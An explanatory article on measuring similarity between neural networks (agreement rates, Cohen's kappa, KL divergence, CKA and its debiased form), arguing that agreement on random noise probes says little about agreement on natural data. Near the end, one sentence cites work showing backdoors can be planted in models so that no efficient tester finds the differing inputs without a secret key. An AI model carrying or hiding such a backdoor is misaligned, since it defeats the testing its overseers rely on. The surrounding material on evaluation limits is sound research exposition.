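# Why agreement on random probe inputs fails to predict agreement on real tasks

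## What does it mean for two models to agree on a set of inputs?

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten labels. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, called neurons, whose settings (the weights) come from training on examples. Researchers often want to know how alike two of these functions are, perhaps to check whether a compressed model still behaves like the original or whether one company has copied another's product. Accuracy alone is too crude a measure, since two models that each get half their answers right may get different halves right. Inspecting the weights helps little, because nobody can tell from them how a network will behave. The usual method is to feed both networks the same inputs and measure how alike the results are.

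Every comparison of this kind involves two choices. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, compared 23 language models with one another, and describe the work as two steps: run a probe dataset through each model, then apply a metric to what comes out. A probe input is an input that a researcher feeds to two models in order to compare them, and the probe distribution is the probability distribution that supplies those inputs. For two classifiers f and g and a probe distribution D, the simplest score is

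agreement(f, g; D) = the probability that f and g give the same top answer on x, when x comes from D.

The agreement rate between two models is defined relative to D, the distribution the inputs are drawn from. Drawing a million probe inputs instead of a thousand gives a more precise estimate of the agreement rate on D, but it doesn't measure agreement on any other distribution.

### Comparing outputs

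In *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues sort more than fifty similarity measures into two families. Functional measures compare two models' outputs or task performance, while representational measures compare what happens in the layers before the output.

Output agreement, a measure in the functional family, is how often, or how closely, two models give the same output on the same inputs. The most common version is the share of probe inputs on which both models rank the same answer first. It is easy to understand, but it ignores confidence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) gives two examples with two classes. Two models that output (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) have different top answers, even though their outputs are almost identical. If the outputs are instead (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49),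 the top answer is the same, but the first model is nearly certain and the second is nearly undecided.

Mean squared difference avoids this problem. The researcher subtracts one output vector from the other, squares the entries, adds them up and averages over the probe inputs. For the first pair of outputs the sum is 0.0008, and for the second it is 0.46. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does a similar job for outputs that are probabilities. If p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities that the two models give to class c, then

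KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) · ln[p(c) / q(c)],

with the sum running over all classes. It is zero when the two outputs match and grows as q gives less probability to the classes that p favours. Goel's first pair comes out at 0.0008 and the second at 0.62. Swapping p and q generally changes the value, so researchers who want a symmetric score often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures each output against the average of the two.

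Counting equal top answers has a further fault: two unrelated models can score well by luck. Goel and colleagues point out that two models with 90% accuracy, whose errors fall independently, will agree on at least 81% of questions. The standard remedy is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models would reach if each kept its own label frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) has a small worked example with six inputs and three classes. One model answers 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 and the other 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 0, so they agree on five of six, or 83%. The first model uses the labels 0, 1 and 2 three times, twice and once; the second uses them four times, once and once. Expected agreement is therefore (3×4 + 2×1 + 1×1)/36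 = 15/36, about 42%, and kappa is 0.71.

Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal when the inputs are noise. In *Black Boxes, White Noise* (2023), Farmahinifarahani and Lopes fed random images to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and it labelled far more of them "5" than anything else, and very few "0" or "8". Two unrelated classifiers that each call 90% of noise images "5" would agree at least 81% of the time, with a kappa near zero. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes addressed this by altering noise images step by step until one model's answers spread evenly over the classes, which brings chance agreement for ten classes down to 10%.

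Goel and colleagues object that kappa is still too high for two accurate models, so they subtract the agreement that the models' accuracies would produce by chance. This correction works for exam questions but not for images of random pixels, which have no right answers against which to measure accuracy.

### Comparing representations

An input's representation at a given layer is the vector of activations it produces there, with one number for each neuron. Representations are hard to compare across networks because neurons have no common order, so the twelfth neuron in one network has no particular relation to the twelfth in another. The two layers may also differ in size.

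Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, got round this by comparing how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another. If one network places two photographs close together and a third far away, the question is whether the other network does so too. Their score, linear centered kernel alignment or linear CKA, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

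X is a table of the first network's activations, with a row for each probe input and a column for each neuron. Y is the corresponding table for the second network, with the same inputs in the same rows. The researcher first subtracts each column's mean from that column, which is the "centered" in the name. Yᵀ is Y with rows and columns swapped, so each entry of YᵀX is calculated by multiplying the activations of one neuron from each network on every input and adding up the products. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator therefore grows when neurons in the two networks rise and fall together across the probe inputs, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. With a single neuron in each layer, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons' activations.

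CKA compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Kornblith and colleagues show that its numerator can also be computed by taking the table of dot products between every pair of inputs in one network (XXᵀ), multiplying it entry by entry with the same table from the other (YYᵀ), and adding up the results. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly preserves this arrangement and leaves the score unchanged. CKA is the most popular measure of its kind, but changing the representation of a single input can change the score considerably.

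Two related measures are common. Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues developed in neuroscience, makes a table for each network showing how similar its representations are for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two tables. The original version used ordinary correlation within each network and rank correlation between the tables, but researchers can use other measures at either step. Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one network's set of representations to bring it as close as possible to the other's, then reports the remaining distance. Zero means a perfect match.

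A researcher who has chosen linear CKA still has to decide how to combine the scores for many pairs of layers into one. Potter and colleagues averaged over every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other. With this method, the language model phi-4 scored only 0.92 against itself, because early layers do not resemble late ones. When the team matched each layer with its closest counterpart, identical models scored 1.

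Measures that compare outputs and measures that compare representations can disagree. Klabunde and colleagues note that two models can give the same outputs using quite different representations. If the outputs differ, though, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.

### From noise to natural inputs

Probe inputs range from random noise to natural data. A random probe is an input whose pixels or tokens (the word fragments that language models read) a computer draws independently. Structured synthetic inputs are artificial but have some regularity, such as fractals, sentences made from templates, or "Dead Leaves" images, in which random opaque shapes overlap like leaves on the ground. In *IDeaL*, Yavuz, Sarıyıldız and Larlus (2026) adjust the pixels of Dead Leaves images until different patches of an image produce distinct representations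 in the networks under study. Natural inputs are the kind a model meets in training or use, such as photographs or ordinary prose. Potter and colleagues compared language models on four natural datasets: Wikipedia text, two sets of mathematics problems and a set of factual questions. Even so, the CKA scores from Wikipedia text and from one of the mathematics sets matched each other less well than the scores from most other pairs of datasets.

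The pixels in an image of independent noise vary widely, but Yavuz and colleagues observe that image models give the patches of such an image nearly uniform representations. The attention layers, which relate patches to one another, therefore have few differences between patches to use.

Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Almost no point in that space looks like a digit. Natural inputs concentrate in a small, lower-dimensional part of input space called the data manifold. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe a position within it. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, cite estimates of about 14 for MNIST and about 35 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values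 each.

Estimates of a dataset's intrinsic dimension are rough. One common method measures how quickly neighbours accumulate around a data point. In a region of d dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2 to the power d. Pope, Zhu and colleagues used an estimator of this type in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021). Depending on how many neighbours they counted, they got 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values per image. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to the MNIST images of the digit 1. Seven gave between 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85.

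Uniform noise images in the MNIST format vary in 784 independent directions, one for each pixel, while real digits vary in perhaps a dozen. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether natural images lie on or near a manifold, but the argument here depends only on the order of magnitude. Much of the mathematical theory of neural networks has also assumed independent random inputs, and Goldt and colleagues criticise it for leaving out the correlations found in real data.

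### Why use random probes at all?

The real data is often unavailable. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes consider an investigator of software theft who has two model files but neither training set. Developers do not ship the data with the model, and may withhold it for privacy or security. The investigator may not even know what the models are for. An app store that scans submissions for malicious components is in the same position. Random numbers are easy to generate, reveal nobody's records, and can be fed to any model whose input format is known.

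The same need arises in distillation, which trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Agreement is then the goal of training, and the probe inputs are the training data. Yavuz and colleagues list legal restrictions, privacy, proprietary data and cost as reasons to distill without real images.

Noise is only partly neutral as a source of probe inputs. It comes from neither model's training set and favours no particular subject, but uniform noise is as specific a distribution as any other, and hardly any model receives it in use.

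Users of random probes want to learn about behavior on natural inputs, but the agreement score can mislead them in both directions. Two models may agree on noise and differ on the task, or the reverse. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high output agreement on one set of inputs does not make two models functionally similar in general, because the inputs may have been easy, and unfamiliar inputs tend to enlarge differences.

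Farmahinifarahani and Lopes's experiments contain both errors, although their results mostly favour random probes. They compared classifiers from GitHub with reference models on 20,000 random inputs. Their best measure was Spearman rank correlation, which checks whether two models rank the inputs in the same order by the probability of each class. They then tested the classifiers on real data to see which ones did the same job as the reference. Over about a thousand comparisons, judgments based on the random inputs were right 94% of the time.

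The first error occurred in a separate trial with a model that predicts which telephone customers will leave. Comparing outputs on noise flagged seven other models as similar to it. Three also predict customer departures, but according to their developers' descriptions, the other four detect distress in people. The opposite error, missing models that are similar, was more systematic. One reference model was a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, and nearly all the networks in its comparison group had other designs. Forty-one of them could classify the same digits with reasonable accuracy, but rank correlation on noise identified none of them as similar. Counting equal top answers on the balanced noise images identified 12 of the 41.

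## Can agreement on one kind of input guarantee agreement on another?

Suppose two classifiers f and g have agreed on every probe from a distribution P, and a researcher wants to know how often they will agree on natural inputs, which come from another distribution Q. Agreement on the probes guarantees almost nothing about this unless the probes cover the natural inputs or there is some limit on what kinds of function f and g can be.

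### When the probes cover the natural inputs

Let A be the set of inputs on which f and g give different answers. The disagreement rate under P is P(A), the probability that a draw from P lands in A, and the rate under Q is Q(A). Write p(x) and q(x) for the two probability densities, which measure how much probability each distribution puts near x. Then

Q(A) = ∫ q(x) dx = ∫ [q(x)/p(x)] · p(x) dx ≤ M · P(A),

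where the integrals run over A and M is the largest value of the density ratio q(x)/p(x), also written dQ/dP. If no input is more than twice as likely under Q as under P, then M is at most 2, and 1% disagreement on the probes means at most 2% on natural inputs. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, start from the same inequality, with squared differences in place of disagreements.

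The bound becomes useless when natural inputs have almost no probability under P. Suppose they fill a region that a random probe hits one time in a million. All of Q's probability lies in that region but only a millionth of P's does, so M is at least a million. In the best case, M is exactly a million. Suppose a researcher then tries 10,000 random probes and finds no disagreement. If the models disagreed at rate d under P, the chance of finding no disagreement would be (1 − d)^10,000, which drops below 5% once d exceeds about 0.0003. The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate under P is at most about 0.0003. Multiplying by a million gives an upper bound of about 300 on the disagreement rate for natural inputs, which rules nothing out because a rate can't exceed 1.

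Certifying a disagreement rate of at most 1% on natural inputs would require showing that the rate under P is at most 1 in 100 million, which takes about 300 million random probes without a disagreement. Roughly 300 of those would land in the natural region by chance. But 300 draws from Q without a disagreement would certify the same 1%, so the other probes are unnecessary. With only 10,000 random probes, there is a 99% chance that none lands in the region.

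One in a million also overestimates how often noise looks like a digit. Even if an MNIST image only needed each of its 784 pixels to fall in the correct half of its range to look like a digit, uniform noise would meet that condition with probability 2^−784, or about 10^−236. If natural images lie exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, the probability that noise lands on it is zero and M is infinite.

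Using an average of the density ratio instead of its maximum helps a little. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Q(A) ≤ √(mean squared ratio under P) · √P(A), which in the example is 1,000 × 0.017, or 17. The ratio can be unbounded even without inputs as extreme as noise. Kalavasis and colleagues note that it is infinite when P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q is uniform between 1 and 2. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) gives an example in which the two distributions overlap everywhere. On the positive numbers, P has density e^−x and Q has density x·e^−x, so the ratio is x, which has no upper limit.

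No argument can give a useful bound without assumptions about the models, because f and g might agree everywhere outside the natural region and disagree everywhere inside it. Exchanging P and Q in the derivation bounds disagreement on noise by disagreement on natural inputs, but the ratio p(x)/q(x) is infinite wherever noise falls outside the natural region. Two models can therefore agree on every photograph and still disagree on nearly all noise.

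### Functions that random inputs can pin down

For some kinds of function, agreement on random inputs guarantees agreement everywhere. One example is a linear map, in which each output is a weighted sum of the input values. A linear map on 784-pixel images is determined by its outputs on any 784 linearly independent images (none of them a weighted sum of the others). If the images are continuous random noise, they are linearly independent with probability 1. So two linear maps that give the same numerical outputs on 784 noise images also give the same outputs on every handwritten digit.

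Small discrepancies also stay bounded. Suppose the pixels of each probe are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the mean squared difference between the two outputs on the probes is δ. Then the squared difference on any image is at most δ times the sum of that image's squared pixel values. For an image with the same sum as a typical probe, the bound is 784δ, or 784 times the mean on the probes.

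Polynomials are nearly as rigid. A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d zeros, so a random input is unlikely to be one. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to any number of variables. If each coordinate of the input is chosen independently and uniformly from a set of s numbers, a nonzero polynomial of total degree d equals zero with probability at most d/s. Applying the lemma to f − g gives a way to test whether two polynomials f and g are equal using random probes. If they are different polynomials of degree 20 and each coordinate is drawn from a million values, they agree on a random input with probability at most 1 in 50,000, and on two independent inputs with probability at most 1 in 2.5 billion.

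Freivalds' algorithm uses the same idea to check whether a matrix C is the product of matrices A and B. It multiplies both C and AB by a random vector of zeros and ones. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so 20 repetitions leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the error.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma concerns exact equality. Kalavasis and colleagues prove a version for approximate agreement. If f and g are polynomials of degree d and Q belongs to the log-concave family, which includes Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on intervals, then

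mean of (f − g)² under Q ≤ C · R^(2d) · mean of (f − g)² under P,

where C depends only on d and R is the largest value of p(x)/q(x). This ratio is the other way up from the one in M, so P may miss much of Q altogether. If P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q is uniform between 0 and 10, M is infinite but R is only 10. A further version covers distributions that do not overlap at all, by comparing each with a third distribution that covers both. The price rises steeply with the degree: the factor R^(2d) in this example is 100 for degree 1 and 10 billion for degree 5.

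Even simple functions can agree on every probe but differ on other inputs if the probes never vary a part of the input that affects the output. Kalavasis and colleagues show this for inputs whose coordinates are each −1 or 1. Suppose f outputs the first coordinate and g always outputs −1. If every probe has −1 as its first coordinate, f and g agree on all of them, however much the other coordinates vary, but they disagree on any input whose first coordinate is 1.

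### Why neural networks escape

Most neural networks are not polynomials of low degree. Many consist of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on one side of a boundary and a positive value on the other, so a network's behaviour can change in one part of input space without changing elsewhere.

Adding about 1,500 neurons to any digit classifier can change its answers on digits while leaving its answers on noise almost unchanged. Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute difference between neighbouring pixels u and v, because |u − v| = max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u). An MNIST image has 756 pairs of horizontal neighbours. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the differences in a uniform noise image add up to about 252, with a standard deviation of about 7. The total is much lower for digits because they are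 smoother. A row of pixels that crosses two pen strokes contributes about 4, so even 28 such rows add up to about 112. One more neuron can output max(0, 150 − total), with a very large weight in favour of the answer "0". The original and altered networks then agree on practically every noise image, because the total is almost never below 150. On real digits, the altered network answers "0" almost every time. Changing the last neuron to max(0, total − 150) makes the two networks agree on digits and disagree on noise.

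This construction is artificial, but Kalavasis and colleagues saw a similar lack of rigidity in ordinary training. They fitted a polynomial of degree 20 and a ReLU network with six layers and 110 neurons to the function sin(2πx)·sin(2πy), using points from a small rectangle, and then plotted both over a much larger square. Outside the rectangle, the polynomial followed the true function over a good part of the area, but the network failed completely.

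Researchers also train networks to diverge on purpose. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes D-BAT, a method that rewards models for agreeing on the training data and disagreeing on other inputs. The aim is a set of models that do not all rely on the same shortcut. How far networks diverge without such encouragement has to be measured.

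### Bounds that depend on the class of models

The density-ratio bound allows for any disagreement set A, however strange. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider only the sets that two models from a given class can produce. Let H be a class of yes/no classifiers, such as all linear ones. Their HΔH-divergence between P and Q is

d(P, Q) = 2 · max |P(h and h′ disagree) − Q(h and h′ disagree)|,

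where the maximum runs over all pairs h, h′ in H (strictly, it is a supremum). It follows at once that, for any two models in the class,

|disagreement under P − disagreement under Q| ≤ ½ d(P, Q).

The divergence lies between 0 and 2, so half of it is at most 1, the point at which the bound is empty.

When H is simple, this bound can be useful even when the density ratio is infinite. Let H contain all classifiers that output "yes" when a number exceeds some threshold. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1, and let Q put equal probability on 1,000 evenly spaced points in that interval. P gives those points zero probability, so the density ratio is infinite. But two threshold classifiers disagree only on numbers between their thresholds, and every interval has the same probability under P and Q to within 0.001. So if they agree on 99% of draws from P, they agree on at least 98.9% of draws from Q.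 If H could instead pick out the 1,000 points individually, the divergence between P and Q would be the maximum possible. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) shows one pair of datasets with very different divergences under two classes of classifier.

Ben-David and colleagues developed the divergence to predict a classifier's error on a new kind of data. Their main theorem states that

error under Q ≤ error under P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ,

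plus a term for sampling error. Here λ is the lowest total error that any single classifier in H achieves on the two distributions together. It is there because the correct labels may follow a different rule under Q. A comparison of two models from H does not need it.

The divergence can be estimated from unlabelled samples, but the sampling term can be very large. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers that counted 1,600 common words and word pairs to separate positive reviews from negative ones. With about 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product type, the sampling term in the theorem is nearly 10, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 100 million per type. They left this term out because their unlabelled samples were large, though they acknowledged that they had far too little data for the full bound to give meaningful numbers. They estimated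 the divergence roughly, from how well a linear classifier could tell reviews of one product type from reviews of another. This estimate was still useful for ranking product types. The more easily the classifier separated a product type from clothing, the worse a model trained on that type did on clothing reviews.

For neural networks, the divergence between noise and natural images is close to its maximum. As the altered digit classifier shows, the class contains pairs that agree on practically all noise and disagree on most digits, so half the divergence is close to 1. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, report that bounds based on this divergence are usually vacuous in practice, even for shifts between ordinary datasets. They object that the divergence is a maximum over every pair of models, whereas a user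 cares about one particular model, and nobody chose the true labels to make that model fail.

Rosenfeld and Garg's alternative is to keep the model fixed and train a second one, the critic, to agree with it on the original data and disagree with it on the new data. The critic must be a linear function of the first model's internal features or output scores. If even the best critic cannot disagree much on the new data, the first model's error there is probably low. They tested this on 11 image datasets. Excluding models deliberately trained to make the old and new data hard to tell apart, the resulting upper bound on error held in every case when critics used the internal features and in 99% of cases when they used the output scores. Estimates from four earlier methods were at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases.

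The same reasoning would apply to a comparison of two models if the second model's disagreement with the first rose no more from noise to photographs than the best linear critic's does. This is an assumption, and Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that no bound of this kind is possible without one. Their tests involved shifts between sets of real images, whereas noise is very easy to distinguish from photographs. A critic could therefore probably agree with the first model on all the noise and disagree on most of the photographs, which would make the bound uninformative again.

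If the search for a critic misses the largest possible disagreement, the resulting bound looks tighter than it should and may be wrong. Marchant and colleagues proved that the training objective Rosenfeld and Garg used can miss it when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data. When they repeated the experiments with a corrected objective, they found at least as much disagreement as with the old one in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and dataset shift.

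### Proving that two networks are the same everywhere

Well-chosen artificial inputs can sometimes reveal a whole network. The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, with flat pieces joined at creases where a neuron switches on or off. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) describes an attack on networks with one hidden layer that uses only ordinary queries. The attacker moves along a line through input space until the slope of the output changes, then measures the slope on both sides of the crease. The change in slope is proportional to the weights of the neuron responsible. By repeating this for every neuron, the attacker recovers the first layer and then the output layer.

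Such queries succeed where random probes fail because the attacker chooses each one based on earlier answers and knows that the target is a ReLU network of limited size. In a network with one hidden layer, every crease also extends across the whole input space, so a search far from any natural input can still find it. Creases in deeper layers may be confined to a small region. The neuron added to the digit classifier switches on only for smooth images, so a search along lines between noise images would miss it.

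Researchers have since extended exact recovery to deeper networks, but checking the result raises the same problem. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) warns that a copy missing 1% of the weights is not generally correct on 99% of inputs. It proposes measuring coverage, the share of input space where the output does not depend on any missing weight, and estimates it with random inputs. Coverage can be high across the whole space but low in the tiny part that contains natural images.

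Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a chosen region. The strictest goal is f(x) = g(x) for every x, which *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) describes as often too strong a requirement. Looser versions require the numerical outputs to differ by less than some ε, or the top answers to match. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) showed that the ε version is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) showed the same for matching top answers. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known method can quickly rule out all counterexamples in every case.

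Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff, a tool for checking whether a network behaves the same after pruning, which removes some of its weights to make it smaller. VeryDiff passes a box of inputs through both networks together and computes an upper bound on how far their activations can differ at each layer. If the final bound is too loose, the tool splits the box in half and checks each half. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, it was typically more than 300 times faster than a leading general-purpose verifier.

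A faster verifier still cannot prove a property that is false. Pruning always changes a network's behaviour somewhere, so Teuber and colleagues consider it typically impossible to prove that the pruned and original networks give the same top answer over a large part of input space. They instead require a match only where the original network's confidence exceeds a chosen level. Other researchers verify small neighbourhoods around known data points. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this to prove that, within those neighbourhoods, a small part of a network, called a circuit, gives nearly the same outputs as the whole network.

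Proving that two networks agree on all photographs would require a mathematical description of which inputs are photographs, and nobody has one. A proof can instead cover neighbourhoods around real examples, but this requires natural inputs, which users of random probes often lack. Testing is also limited, because two networks can differ on inputs that no efficient tester will find without a secret key, as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions.

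## What does CKA measure when the inputs are random?

Scores that compare representations depend on the probe distribution, just as output agreement does. For linear CKA, this dependence has an exact formula when both networks are linear maps. Let A and B be matrices that turn an input x into the representations Ax and Bx. Suppose the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix S, a table showing how strongly each pair of input coordinates varies together. Then A S Bᵀ is the table of covariances between one network's neurons and the other's, while A S Aᵀ and B S Bᵀ are the corresponding tables within each network. Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator of linear CKA is, up to a constant factor, the sum of the squared covariances between the two networks. With unlimited probe inputs, the score is therefore

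CKA(A, B; S) = ‖A S Bᵀ‖² / (‖A S Aᵀ‖ · ‖B S Bᵀ‖).

The probe distribution affects CKA only through S. White noise has independent coordinates with equal variance, so S is a multiple of the identity matrix and cancels out. CKA then equals ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ · ‖BBᵀ‖), which weights every input direction equally, including those along which natural inputs hardly vary.

### Noise and data weight directions differently

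Suppose each input has 100 coordinates. Network A copies coordinates 1 to 95 and discards the rest, while network B copies coordinates 1 to 90 and 96 to 100. Each keeps 95, and they share 90. On white noise, the numerator is 90 and each norm in the denominator is √95, so CKA is 90/95, or about 0.95.

Now suppose that natural data has variance 1 in directions 91 to 100 and variance 0.01 in the others. Each shared direction adds 0.01² to the numerator, for a total of 0.009. Each network also keeps five directions of variance 1 that the other discards, so each norm is √5.009. CKA is 0.009/5.009, or about 0.002. If the sign of direction 93 determines the correct label, a classifier can compute the label from A's representation. B discards that direction, so if the directions are independent, no classifier that uses only B's representation can do better than guessing.

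White noise can just as easily give a low score where natural data gives a high one. If C copies directions 1 to 45 and 91 to 100, and D copies directions 46 to 100, they share only 10 of the 55 directions that each keeps, so their CKA on white noise is 10/55, or 0.18. Those 10 directions carry almost all the variance in the natural data, so their CKA on that data is 0.9996.

Photographs have uneven variances of this kind because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Their shared brightness, the direction in which both brighten together, has variance 1.95. Their contrast, the direction in which one brightens as the other darkens, has variance 0.05. CKA squares these variances, so shared brightness counts about 1,500 times as much as contrast. On white noise the two count equally. A network that responds to fine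 contrast and one that ignores it can therefore look quite different on noise and almost the same on photographs.

For linear maps A and B, a CKA of exactly 1 on white noise guarantees a score of 1 on any data that produces varying representations. A score of 1 requires AᵀA and BᵀB to be proportional, which means the two maps arrange every set of inputs identically, apart from overall scale. A score slightly below 1 guarantees much less. If A copies all 784 pixels of an MNIST image and B drops one, white noise gives √(783/784), or about 0.9994. Yet if the data varied only in that pixel, B would give every image the same representation.

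The CKA score for two linear maps depends on the inputs only through their covariance S, so artificial inputs with the same S as the natural data give exactly the same score, even if they look nothing like photographs. Trained networks are not linear, so matching S does not guarantee the same score. In a ReLU network, noise and photographs with the same S can activate different neurons and so pass through different linear maps.

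Two networks can also score high on natural data yet differ in a low-variance direction that the label depends on. Kornblith and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and found that the networks mainly shared their highest-variance directions. In the last layer before the output, the shared part had about 10 dimensions, the same as the number of classes. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that almost all the components of a representation must be removed before its CKA distance from the original exceeds the distance between two training runs.

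### Random inputs are nearly orthogonal

Independent noise images are all about equally unlike one another. Once the mean image is subtracted, the cosine of the angle between two noise images with d pixel values averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. That is about 0.036 for images of MNIST size and 0.0026 for images of ImageNet size, so the noise images are nearly orthogonal. In contrast, two images of a handwritten 1 usually resemble each other more than either resembles a 0.

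A small set of noise images has hardly any structure for CKA to compare. The table of dot products has large values on the diagonal, where each image is compared with itself, and values near zero elsewhere. Any layer that roughly preserves angles and lengths produces a similar table. Two such tables match well because both have large diagonals, so ordinary CKA is high even for unrelated representations.

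Suppose the activation tables X and Y each have n rows and p columns, filled with independent Gaussian numbers of mean 0 and variance 1, so that neither table contains any information about the other. The calculation is easiest with the uncentered dot-product tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and centering the columns would barely change the result.

- Each diagonal entry of XXᵀ is a sum of p squares, so it is about p. Each other entry is a sum of p products with mean 0 and variance p.
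- The numerator of CKA is the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ. The n diagonal entries contribute about p² each, or np² in total. The other products are positive as often as negative and cancel on average.
- The squared norm of XXᵀ is about np² from the diagonal plus n²p from the other entries, which equals np(n + p). The squared norm of YYᵀ is about the same, so the denominator is also np(n + p).

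Dividing gives

CKA ≈ np² / [np(n + p)] = p/(n + p).

With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, two unrelated representations score about 0.91. Bringing this floor down to 0.05 would take 190,000 inputs.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the effect with random tables. They kept one table at 1,024 inputs by 1,024 features and varied the number of features in the other from 10 to 250,000. The approximation they cite for two tables of different widths is

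CKA ≈ √[p₁/(p₁ + n + 1) · p₂/(p₂ + n + 1)].

For their tables, this gives 0.07 at 10 features, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000, although the true similarity is always zero. A researcher who compares one small layer with increasingly wide layers could wrongly attribute this rise to the networks.

Natural inputs have a floor too, but it is usually much lower. It depends on how many directions carry the variance, which the participation ratio measures:

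γ = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along a representation's principal directions. If d directions have equal variance and the rest have none, γ is d. For the 100-direction data above, with ten directions of variance 1 and ninety of variance 0.01, γ is about 12. Suppose a researcher shuffles the rows of Y, so that they no longer correspond to the rows of X. Averaged over all possible shuffles, ordinary CKA is √(γ_X γ_Y)/(n − 1), with both ratios calculated from the observed representations. With 1,000 inputs and a γ of 12 for each network, the floor is only about 0.01. Noise spreads the variance over as many directions as it can, and this pushes the floor towards 1.

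Murphy and colleagues found the same problem when they compared image networks' responses to photographs of objects with recordings of brain activity from people who saw the same photographs. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the photographs. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher with the correct order than with the shuffled one for brain scans, and no different for magnetic recordings. It was also high when random numbers replaced the recordings. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models, where adding noise to the representations or shuffling them raised ordinary CKA.

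### What debiasing corrects

The diagonal creates the floor, so the remedy is to remove it. Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version of CKA that Kornblith and colleagues added to an updated version of their paper, using earlier work by Song and colleagues and by Székely and Rizzo. Let K be the table XXᵀ with its diagonal set to zero. Write rᵢ for the sum of row i and t for the sum of the whole table. For i ≠ j, the adjusted entry is

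K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + t/[(n − 1)(n − 2)],

and the diagonal of K̃ stays at zero. The unusual divisors make the centering correct for a table without a diagonal. The researcher does the same with YYᵀ to get L̃ and calculates

debiased CKA = Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̃ᵢⱼ² · Σ L̃ᵢⱼ²).

The debiased score can range from −1 to 1. For the two unrelated Gaussian tables with 1,000 inputs, it is typically within about 0.0014 of zero, compared with 0.91 for the ordinary score. In Murphy and colleagues' tests, it stayed near zero for random tables of every width and for shuffled brain recordings. For correctly ordered brain scans, it was small but positive, and it reproduced a known pattern in which early visual areas match early network layers best. The magnetic recordings showed no similarity to the networks after debiasing.

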